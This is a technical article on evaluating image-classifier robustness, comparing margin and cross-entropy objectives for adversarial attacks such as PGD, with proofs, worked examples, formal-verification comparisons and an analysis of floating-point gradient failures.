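# Minimum-margin criteria for choosing the strongest adversarial example in robustness evaluation

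## How robustness is tested by searching for a misclassified input

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a machine-learning classifier now misclassifies. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. A classifier is robust at an image if no permitted alteration of the image makes the classifier misclassify it. Even a small photograph has too many permitted alterations to check them all, so researchers run a search algorithm, called an attack, around each test image and count the images for which it finds no misclassified version.

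The search needs a score to rank candidate inputs. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are also trained to minimise. The main alternative is the margin, which is the classifier's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class. A minimum-margin criterion selects the candidate with the lowest margin as the strongest adversarial example.

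### Logits, probabilities and the margin

A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers for an input, the logits z_1 to z_K, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), which are positive and sum to one. It leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so logits and probabilities always give the same prediction. If y is the true class, the two scores are:

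CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

m = z_y − (the largest z_i with i ≠ y)

Suppose a classifier sorts images into three classes, cat, dog and fox, and is given an image of a cat. The table gives invented outputs for the original image and two altered versions.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | CE | Margin m | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.46 | +1.0 | cat |
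| Version A | 1.2, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.373, 0.503, 0.124 | 0.99 | −0.3 | dog |
| Version B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | 1.03 | +0.1 | cat |

A positive margin means a correct prediction, a negative margin means a mistake, and zero means a tie. Papers differ in the sign they use. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimise m. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, maximise −m, which they call the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and which is also known as the margin loss. Some attacks fix one rival class t in advance and try to reduce the targeted margin, z_y − z_t. In version A the targeted margin is −0.3 for dog and +1.1 for fox.

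The margin m is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the common informal description, "top logit minus runner-up", matches it only when the classifier is right. For the original image, both give 1.0. For version A, dog leads and cat comes second, so the top logit minus the runner-up is +0.3, while m is −0.3. An algorithm that minimised the unsigned gap would push version A back towards the tie between cat and dog, undoing a successful attack. It could also settle on a near-tie between dog and fox with cat far behind, where the gap is tiny although the image is badly misclassified. The criterion therefore has to be the signed margin m. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, define the "most adversarial example" as the permitted input with the lowest m. Ties aside, that lowest value is negative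 exactly when some permitted input is misclassified.

### Projected gradient descent

The perturbation set is the set of permitted inputs. In image classification, it usually contains every valid image whose pixels are all within some ε of the original's, a region called an ℓ∞ ball. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical ε is 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. An adversarial example is a member of the perturbation set whose largest logit belongs to a class other than y.

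What the tester would really like to maximise is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. That function is flat almost everywhere and gives no hint about which way to move. So attacks climb a smoother surrogate score L instead, and the standard way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It ascends when the score is a loss, but the name has stuck.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. One step reads:

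x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign( ∇L(x(k), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel grew slightly brighter, with the network's weights held fixed. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. For an ℓ∞ ball this is the steepest permitted direction, and Mądry and colleagues add that it makes α easier to choose. The projection Π returns any pixel outside the perturbation set to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If every step darkens the pixel, four steps bring it to 112. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection would return it to 112.

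The search usually begins at a random point of the set, because the loss surface around the original image can be misleadingly flat or lead into a poor local optimum. The rest of the search is deterministic, so only a different start can change the outcome, and testers often repeat the run from several starts. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical setup with 20 steps on cross-entropy, α equal to a quarter of ε, a random start, and three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image.

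### Why a failed search proves nothing

Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the classifier, seeing the wrong label and checking that the pixels stayed within bounds. A failed attack shows only that the search found nothing, and a misclassified image may still exist within those bounds. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true share. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true risk and its measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

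How loose the bound is depends on how extensively an attack searches as well as on its method. For their network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% robust accuracy with 40 PGD steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They then offered an MNIST model as a public challenge, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, lowered its measured robust accuracy to 88.21% by tuning PGD alone. Mądry and colleagues also found that 100,000 random starts around a single image end at very similar cross-entropy values. Restarts still lowered the measured accuracy, so on some images, runs with similar values evidently differed in whether they caused a misclassification.

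The gap can be far larger. Uesato and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero. They changed both the search procedure and the score, so these drops don't measure the effect of the margin alone.

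Because the error is one-sided, if two attacks run on the same model, images and perturbation set, the one that gives the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value, even though that value is unknown. Comparisons between scores depend on this. The attack success rate, the complementary figure, needs more care because papers differ on how to count images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, counts them as successes at distance zero, while other papers leave them out.

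### Three jobs for one score

An attack needs a score whose gradient the algorithm follows, a rule for choosing which candidate to keep from all those found across steps, restarts and target classes, and a test for whether the attack succeeded. Papers often use the term "the loss" as if a single quantity served all three purposes.

In the pseudocode of Gowal and colleagues, the algorithm takes gradient steps on a surrogate, such as cross-entropy or the margin loss, but replaces the stored candidate only when a second function, the "loss of interest", has risen. If that function is the 0–1 loss, the run can stop at the first misclassification. The 0–1 loss detects misclassification exactly, but it cannot rank failed candidates because it gives them all the same value.

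Other attacks differ in how they guide the search, define success, and choose which point to keep. APGD, Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD, guides its search by one objective and keeps the point where that objective was highest. Whenever it halves its step size, it resumes from the kept point, so its rule for keeping points also affects where the search goes next. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack, which guides its search by the margin and counts a negative margin as success, but keeps the successful input that changes the image least.

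Confusing the job of steering the search with the job of choosing which point to keep causes errors. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the path, even if that point did not fool the model and an earlier one did. The fault was in the rule for choosing which point to keep, not in the score that steered the search, and storing the best point found so far fixes it.

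Which point counts as "best" depends on the criterion. Suppose a search passes through versions A and B in the table above. Version A is misclassified, but version B has the higher cross-entropy and is classified correctly. An attack that keeps only the candidate with the highest cross-entropy, and tests only that one, will discard version A and record the cat image as robust. More search effort does not necessarily help. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example of a three-class, single-layer network that correctly classifies the point with the highest surrogate loss. If the attack tests every candidate it visits, version A counts as a success whatever the keeping rule. Any advantage of the margin over cross-entropy must then come from how it steers the search, including the choice of points from which to resume.

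### A small margin and a small distance

The margin is computed from the classifier's outputs, so a small margin does not necessarily mean that a small change to the image would change its label. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten shrinks every margin tenfold but leaves the predictions, and so the distances to the nearest mistake, unchanged.

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, search for the worst error within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run yields the robust accuracy for every ε. Despite its name, the minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues is a fixed-budget attack, because it searches for the most negative margin within a set distance.

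When the fast minimum-norm attack has not yet found a misclassified input, it estimates the remaining distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. The original cat image has a margin of 1.0. If the margin can fall by 50 for each unit of pixel change (on a scale from 0 to 1), the estimated distance is 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. If it can fall by only 10, the estimated distance is 0.1, which exceeds the budget, so the attack should fail. The estimate assumes the network is linear between the image and the boundary, so it becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

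### How cross-entropy became the default

Attacks adopted cross-entropy from training. Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and a loss for a chosen wrong class, commonly cross-entropy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the training loss as linear around the image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The training code already computed this loss, so the attack needed no separate objective. The step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. For deep networks it is an approximation, but it fooled one on 89.4% of MNIST test images with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range.

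Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, using a targeted minimum-norm attack that minimised distance plus a constant c times the objective. They preferred the sixth, which is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's logit, cut off at zero. They called cross-entropy the worst performer, but their results for it were better than that suggests. With their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy and the sixth objective both succeeded on every MNIST image, though cross-entropy needed alterations about a quarter larger (4.35 against 3.47 in Euclidean distance for a random target class). Three objectives built on probabilities did worse, reaching a random target only 44% to 55% of the time. The fifth objective, a logarithm of the target's probability that is closely related to cross-entropy,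 came within 7% of the sixth objective's distances.

They attribute the poor results of cross-entropy to the difficulty of choosing the constant c. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, so no single c could balance it against the distance term along the whole path between them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also favours objectives on the logits, which vary roughly linearly where the loss can vary exponentially. However, PGD has no c, and its sign function discards the gradient's size, which matters only if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The 2016 comparison is therefore good evidence that the objective matters, but only indirect evidence about PGD.

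Mądry and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the highest loss that an attacker could reach within the perturbation set. Because the training loss was cross-entropy, PGD on cross-entropy was the natural attack. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, but it was slightly weaker on their own models, which gave users of PGD little reason to switch. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, it left accuracy at 94.0%, against 93.2% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy at 46.8% after 30 steps, while cross-entropy left it at 45.8% after 20.

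Doubts grew when defences that had passed the same test were later broken. By 2020, Croce and Hein had named cross-entropy and the fixed step size as two reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness. Cinà and colleagues report that most attacks now use cross-entropy, a difference of logits or a rescaled version of that difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss as the typical objectives for PGD. Durgule's August 2026 evaluation still uses only cross-entropy.

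## Mathematical evidence: the margin decides misclassification and cross-entropy does not

The sign of the margin m shows whether a classifier is right about a single input. Gao and colleagues extend this to a whole perturbation set. A classifier is robust at an image with true class y exactly when

z_y(x′) − (the largest z_i(x′) with i ≠ y) ≥ 0 for every permitted x′.

A single permitted input with a negative margin violates the condition, so the lowest margin in the set, m*, determines whether the condition holds. The most adversarial example is the input with this margin.

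Gao and colleagues describe robustness as a prediction that stays the same across the set, whereas the condition requires the prediction to be the true class. The two are equivalent for images that the classifier gets right before any attack. A classifier that labelled every permitted version of a cat image "dog" would never change its prediction but would fail the condition.

The "≥" in the condition counts a tie, where a wrong logit equals the true one, as correct. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) count ties as errors, which means the margin must be strictly positive throughout the set. The two conventions differ only on an image whose m* is exactly zero.

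### Minimising the margin solves the original problem

Replacing the 0–1 loss with a smoother score normally changes the problem, so that the best answer to the new problem may be a poor answer to the old one. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that this does not happen with the margin. For each rival class j they define the negative margin,

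M_j(x′) = z_j(x′) − z_y(x′),

which is the targeted margin with its sign reversed. Let j* and x* be the rival class and the permitted input that together make M as large as possible. Their Proposition 1 states that if this largest value is positive, x* is an adversarial example, and that otherwise the image has none. Either way, x* maximises the 0–1 loss.

The proof goes through the possible signs of the largest value:

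- **Positive.** Class j* has a larger logit than y at x*, so the classifier makes a mistake there. The 0–1 loss is 1, which is the most it can be.
- **Negative.** No other pairing of rival and input gives a higher value, so every rival's logit is below the true class's logit at every permitted input. The classifier is right everywhere, the 0–1 loss is zero everywhere, and x* trivially attains the maximum.
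- **Zero.** The published proof skips this case. A rival ties with y at x*, and no rival gets ahead anywhere. If ties count as correct, there is no adversarial example, as the proposition states. If ties count as errors, x* is one. The result can fail only if the software breaks ties by the order of the classes, because then the tie at x* might go to the true class and a tie elsewhere to a rival.

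The argument holds for any network, even one that is not linear, convex or continuous, provided that a lowest margin exists. Robey and colleagues point out that a similar theorem by Gowal and colleagues covered only linear functions. The result is so general because it follows almost directly from the definition of a prediction. It still matters in practice, because an attacker who could minimise the margin perfectly would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. An attacker can also succeed without minimising the margin perfectly, since any misclassified input is enough and most do not have the lowest margin in their set.

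The proof also uses only the sign of M, which other scores share. The probability margin (the highest wrong probability minus the true class's probability) is positive for the same inputs as M, because softmax preserves the order of the classes. The DLR loss divides the margin loss by a positive number, which keeps the sign. A perfect search on any of these scores would find a misclassified input whenever one exists, though each might find a different one. The proposition is therefore a reason to prefer any of these scores to cross-entropy, but not to prefer one of them to another.

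The proposition also splits the problem into K − 1 separate minimizations, one for each rival's targeted margin. The smallest of the resulting minima equals the lowest margin over the set. Each targeted margin is as smooth as the network, whereas m has a kink wherever the highest-scoring rival changes. Attacks that treat each rival separately, such as the BETA algorithm of Robey and colleagues, rely on this identity.

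### How closely cross-entropy follows the margin

Cross-entropy depends on the same logit differences as the margin, but it adds up all the rivals instead of picking out the strongest. Taking exp(z_y) out of the sum in its definition gives

CE = log(1 + S), where S = Σ exp(z_i − z_y) over all i ≠ y.

S has K − 1 positive terms. The largest belongs to the strongest rival and equals e^(−m). S is therefore at least e^(−m) and at most K − 1 times that, so

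log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)).

Cross-entropy is close to the lower limit when one wrong class has nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class, and it reaches the upper limit when all the wrong classes have equal probability.

With two classes, there is only one rival class, so the limits coincide and cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)). This falls as m rises, so the candidate with the highest cross-entropy also has the lowest margin.

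With K > 2 classes, a CE between log 2 and log K can come from either a correct or an incorrect prediction. By the left-hand inequality, a mistake always has a CE above log 2. By the right-hand one, a correct prediction with a positive margin always has a CE below log K. The ambiguous range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, and its upper end rises to 4.61 for a hundred classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

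In terms of the true class's probability, the same range runs from 1/K to 1/2. Above 1/2, no other class can be more probable, and below 1/K, at least one must be. Suppose the true class has a probability of 30% in a ten-class problem. If the other nine classes share the remaining 70% equally, each has about 8% and the prediction is correct. If one of them has the whole 70%, the prediction is wrong. CE is 1.20 in both cases because it depends only on the true class's probability.

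The inequalities also show how far the two scores can drift apart. Rearranged, they become

−log S ≤ m ≤ log(K − 1) − log S,

so a given CE fixes the margin to within log(K − 1), or 2.20 for ten classes. Now consider the input with the highest CE in the perturbation set. Its S is at least as large as the S of the most adversarial example, which is at least e^(−m*). Its margin is therefore at most m* + log(K − 1).

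An exact maximiser of cross-entropy (CE) can therefore miss an adversarial example only when m* lies between −log(K − 1) and zero. With ten classes, if some permitted input is misclassified by more than 2.20 logits, the input with the highest CE is misclassified too. Failures are possible only on images where even the strongest attack causes misclassification by a small margin. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the margins by ten but leaves this range unchanged, so the range becomes a tenth as large relative to the margins.

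### Three cases in which the scores disagree

Robey and colleagues construct two cases in which cross-entropy favours the wrong candidate. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a gradient-based attack, reports a third case from a trained network. The table gives the scores for each pair of candidates.

| Case | Candidate | CE | Margin m | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed probabilities, 10 classes | A | 2.21 | +0.10 | correct |
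| | B | 0.71 | −0.04 | wrong |
| Trained network, 10 classes | first | 1.196 | +0.402 | correct |
| | second | 1.057 | −0.503 | wrong |
| Two-dimensional classifier, 3 classes | highest CE | 0.970 | +0.200 | correct |
| | lowest margin | 0.920 | −0.131 | wrong |

In the first case, Robey and colleagues compare two possible outputs for K classes, with the first class as the true one:

A = (1/K + δ, 1/K − δ, 1/K, …, 1/K)

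B = (0.5 − δ, 0.5 + δ, 0, …, 0)

They call these logit vectors but take logarithms of the entries directly, treating them as probabilities. The table uses K = 10 and δ = 0.01. Output A gives the true class 11%, one rival 9% and the other eight 10% each, so the classifier is narrowly right. Output B gives the true class 49%, one rival 51% and the other eight zero, so it is narrowly wrong. The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to the best rival's, which is log(0.11/0.10) for A and log(0.49/0.51) for B. CE is about three times as high for A, the correct output, as for B. As K grows and δ shrinks, CE for A grows without limit while CE for B stays near 0.69. Softmax cannot produce B's exact zeros, but it can get arbitrarily close to them.

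That case shows that such outputs are possible, but not that a network produces them. Liu and colleagues give two altered versions of one natural image, both within 8/255 of the original, with the network's logits for all ten classes. In the first version, the true class has a logit of 1.438 and its best rival has 1.036. In the second, the true class has 2.864 and the same rival has 3.367, so the network misclassifies the image. CE is lower for the misclassified version because the true class is more probable there (34.7% against 30.3%). The rival's probability rose from 20.2% to 57.5% at the expense of the eight other classes. All twenty logits lie between −1.5 and 3.4, so a window of 2.20 is far from negligible for this network.

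Liu and colleagues call inputs like the first version "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and report an incidence of 1.5% to 3% in their tests. They also plotted the true class's probability, and its lead over the best rival, across random perturbations of six images, projected onto a plane. The lowest regions of the two plots coincided for three of the six images. The plots illustrate that the two scores can be lowest in different places, but six images and a two-dimensional projection cannot show where the true optima lie.

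The remaining case deals with the optimum directly. Robey and colleagues take a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are (−x₁′, −x₀′, x₀′) when x₀ is the horizontal coordinate and x₁ the vertical one. The original point is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the attacker may move the point by up to 0.8 in Euclidean distance. If the attacker moves it by a horizontally and b vertically, the logits become

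(1 − b, −a, a).

The margin is 1 − b − |a|. Moving up lowers the true class's logit and moving sideways raises one rival's, and both reduce the margin at the same rate. The best move therefore goes equally far in each direction, with a and b both about 0.566. The logits are then roughly (0.434, −0.566, 0.566), so the model predicts the third class.

For cross-entropy, S is (e^a + e^(−a)) · e^(b − 1). A sideways move now helps much less, because it raises one rival and lowers the other, and S includes both. Near a = 0 the two effects almost cancel. It follows from calculus that any sideways move within the disc lowers S more through the lost vertical movement than it raises S directly, so CE is highest at a = 0 and b = 0.8. The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), and the classifier still classifies the input correctly. The attacker has maximised CE exactly and found no adversarial example, although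 some exist. More steps or restarts could not help an attack that tested only this point.

If the attacker in this example could move each coordinate independently by up to 0.8, as in an ℓ∞ ball, both scores would choose the same corner and both attacks would succeed. But the same failure can also occur in an ℓ∞ ball. Suppose a classifier has a single input t between −1 and 1 and logits (0, 0.3t − 0.2, −1.2 − t), and the first class is the true one. In one dimension, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are the same. CE is highest at t = −1, where it is 0.89 and the prediction is correct. At t = 1, CE is only 0.80, but the input is misclassified because the second class leads by 0.1.

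### Why an upper bound helps the defender and not the attacker

Cross-entropy is a sound choice for training because it limits the error from above. A mistake has a CE of at least log 2, so the 0–1 loss never exceeds CE divided by log 2. (Robey and colleagues call CE itself an upper bound, which is right for base-2 logarithms. Natural logarithms require the division by log 2. For example, output B has a CE of 0.71 but a 0–1 loss of 1.) Reducing CE in training therefore lowers the maximum possible error. If the highest CE in each image's perturbation set averages 0.07, at most about 10% of the images can have an adversarial example.

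An attacker tries to increase the error, but maximising an upper bound such as CE does not guarantee this. CE can be large while the 0–1 loss is zero, as with output A. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should instead maximise a lower bound on the error. The margin loss can exceed 1, so it is not strictly a lower bound, but capping it at 1 makes it one without changing whether the attack succeeds. When the attacker maximises a lower bound, adversarial training is no longer a zero-sum game, because the defender minimises a different function.

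They also argue that training on inputs with high cross-entropy guarantees no improvement in robustness. This is too strong if the maximisation is exact, because the highest CE in the perturbation set, divided by log 2, is still an upper bound on the worst 0–1 loss in that set. If the highest CE is below log 2, the classifier is robust at that image. Their argument is stronger in practice, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and the CE at another point in the set does not bound the worst-case loss.

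A small CE guarantees a small error, but a defender may also want to know that approaching the lowest achievable CE means approaching the lowest achievable error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves guarantees of this second kind for adversarial training. For convex losses, which include two-class cross-entropy, its guarantee depends on how the data are distributed, even though the attacker loses nothing by using CE with two classes.

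### What the proposition does not guarantee

Proposition 1 concerns the lowest margin in the whole perturbation set, but a gradient search on a deep network may stop at a local minimum, where every small move raises the margin although a lower value exists elsewhere. If the margin there is positive, the image may or may not be robust, and choosing the right score does not help to decide. A search on cross-entropy might pass through a misclassified input that the margin search never reaches. The proposition identifies the best input to find but does not establish which score leads a search there more reliably.

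*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that PGD on the hinge loss, a margin-based score, "did not work well" against networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. The attacks therefore used cross-entropy, even against networks trained on the hinge loss. The usual hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. It is flat once m exceeds 1, so its gradient there is zero and a search that starts from a confidently classified image has no direction to follow. The unclipped margin loss does not have this flat part, so the result is evidence against clipping more than against the margin.

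Once the margin m is negative, the image counts as one error, whether m is −0.1 or −10, so lowering m further does not change robust accuracy.

### Formal verification bounds the same quantity from below

The margin of any permitted input is an upper bound on m*. A successful attack brings that bound below zero, which proves that the classifier is not robust. Formal verifiers compute a lower bound on m*. If the lower bound is positive, no adversarial example exists and the verifier certifies robustness. If it is negative and the attack has failed, the image remains undecided.

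Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, determine exactly whether small networks are robust at such images. They use a solver to check whether any permitted input gives another class a larger logit than the true class, which would make the margin negative. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the classifier is robust at that image. The method requires both the network and the condition being checked to be piecewise linear. A comparison between two logits is linear, whereas cross-entropy contains exponentials, so the margin also suits exact methods better.

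The networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output their input v if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose v is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The solver represents the unit's output w by a switch a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·a, w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces w = v, and setting a = 0 forces w = 0. Many switches would make the search impractically long, but a unit needs no switch if its input cannot change sign within the perturbation set. In a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLU units, only about 121 units per image had inputs that could change sign at ε = 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). The verifier also discards any rival class whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of another class.

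Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact robust accuracy of this architecture at four values of ε, training a separate network for each. The table lists the exact values between the upper bound from PGD and the lower bound from an earlier verifier, which approximated the network's possible outputs.

| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier verifier's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
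| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

PGD missed adversarial examples for only 0.27% of the test images at ε = 0.1, but for almost 10% at ε = 0.4. It failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was just under ε away. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that such images have fewer misclassified inputs within reach, so a random start is less likely to lead to one. The comparison does not show how much of the shortfall came from the score and how much from an incomplete search.

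Improving the attack can narrow the gap between measured and exact robust accuracy without closing it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* compares PGD with exact verification on another small MNIST network at ε = 0.4. The exact robust accuracy was 52.40%, while PGD with five random starts gave an estimate of 54.96%. An improved version that targeted the second most likely class and smoothed the network's kinks when computing gradients lowered the estimate to 54.09%.

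Exact answers quickly become slow to compute. For the ε = 0.1 network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples took 136 seconds per image, because far more of its units could change sign. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver could only narrow this network's robust accuracy to between 92.79% and 95.79%.

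## Gradient analysis: how each score steers the search

Two scores with the same best candidate can lead PGD to different images, because each step depends only on the score's gradient at the current image.

The scores compared here depend on the image only through the logits, so each score's gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. Let g_i be the gradient of the logit z_i with respect to the pixels, and let s be the wrong class with the largest logit. A positive weight on g_i pushes z_i up at the next step, and a negative weight pushes it down.

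### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

The derivative of log Σ exp(z_j) is Σ p_j g_j, which gives

∇CE = −g_y + Σ p_j g_j = −(1 − p_y) g_y + Σ p_i g_i (the last sum over i ≠ y).

Cross-entropy therefore pushes the true class's logit down and every rival's logit up, each rival in proportion to its probability. The margin loss, z_s − z_y, pushes only two logits:

∇(margin loss) = g_s − g_y.

The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the first gradient can also take the form

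∇CE = (1 − p_y) · Σ w_i (g_i − g_y), with w_i = p_i / (1 − p_y) and i ≠ y.

The weights w_i add up to one, so the cross-entropy gradient points along a weighted average of the directions towards all the rivals, while the margin loss gradient points towards the strongest rival. The factor 1 − p_y changes only the length of the cross-entropy gradient. With two classes there is only one rival, so both gradients point in the same direction.

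For the original cat image from the first section, with probabilities of 0.629 for cat, 0.231 for dog and 0.140 for fox, w is 62% for dog and 38% for fox. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel slightly leaves the cat logit unchanged, raises the dog logit by 1 and lowers the fox logit by 3. An attack using the margin loss brightens this pixel, because that raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit. An attack using cross-entropy darkens it, because 0.231 × 1 − 0.140 × 3 is negative, which means brightening would lower the loss.

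The weights depend on the scale of the logits. If the network's logits were ten times as large, dog's share would rise to 99.3%, and the direction of the cross-entropy gradient would almost match that of the margin loss. If they were a tenth as large, dog and fox would have almost equal shares. Multiplying the logits by a constant can therefore change the path of a cross-entropy attack even when it leaves every prediction unchanged.

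### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The factor 1 − p_y is close to zero when the classifier is confident in class y. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, the factor is about 0.27 when y leads by 1 logit, 0.000045 when it leads by 10, and 4 × 10^−8 when it leads by 17.

For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD's sign function discards this factor. For Euclidean balls, Croce and Hein divide the gradient by its length, which also removes it. High confidence therefore hinders these attacks only because computers store numbers with limited precision.

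Suppose the true class leads one rival by 17 logits, and all other classes are much lower. Relative to the true class, the rival's exponential is e^−17, or 4.1 × 10^−8. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^−23, about 1 + 1.2 × 10^−7. The softmax has to divide by 1 + 4.1 × 10^−8, which is less than halfway to that number, so the computer rounds it to 1. The two coefficients then come out as follows:

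| Coefficient | Exact value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| True class, p_y − 1 | −4.1 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Rival, p_s | 4.1 × 10^−8 | 4.1 × 10^−8 |

The rival's coefficient stays nonzero because single precision represents numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. The computed gradient is now a multiple of g_s instead of g_s − g_y, so it no longer includes a term for the true class.

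This can reverse the sign of the computed gradient. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit by 1 and the true class's logit by 3. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it increases the true class's lead by 2. But the computed gradient is positive, so PGD brightens it. With the margin loss, the coefficients are exactly 1 and −1 regardless of the lead, so PGD darkens the pixel.

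The push on the true class is lost once e^(−lead) falls below 2^−24, at a lead of about 16.6. Several equally strong rivals can raise this threshold, by up to 2.2 for ten classes. At much larger leads, the rival's exponential underflows, meaning it is too small to store and becomes zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the underflow threshold at a lead of about 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision (64 bits). In half precision (16 bits) it is 16.6, because the smallest positive number in that format is 2^−24. Past the underflow threshold, every coefficient is zero, so the sign function returns zero and PGD does not move. The measured robust accuracy is then roughly the accuracy on unaltered images.

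Croce and Hein demonstrated this failure on a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues had trained as a defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy for 1,000 test images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack far more successful without changing any of the network's predictions. Yu and Xu later plotted the gap between the two largest logits for the same defence and found values in the thousands. Dividing by 1,000 reduces a gap of 10,000 to 10, where single precision works well.

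### Does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Few networks have leads in the thousands. Yu and Xu also plotted the leads of two other CIFAR-10 defences, one of them trained with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. None exceeded 10. They nevertheless argue that rounding errors weaken cross-entropy attacks on such networks, and they designed a loss to limit the damage. MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", is cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

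MIFPE = CE(T·z / Δ, y), where Δ is the largest logit minus the second largest.

T is a constant set to about 1. The software treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Before the attack succeeds, the true class therefore leads by exactly T in the rescaled logits, and neither underflow nor the loss of the true class's coefficient can occur.

To support the argument, they ran PGD on the TRADES network with T fixed at various values. In half precision, the relative error of a two-class gradient was smallest near T = 1, and the attack tended to be stronger where the error was smaller. They concluded that the error weakened the attack.

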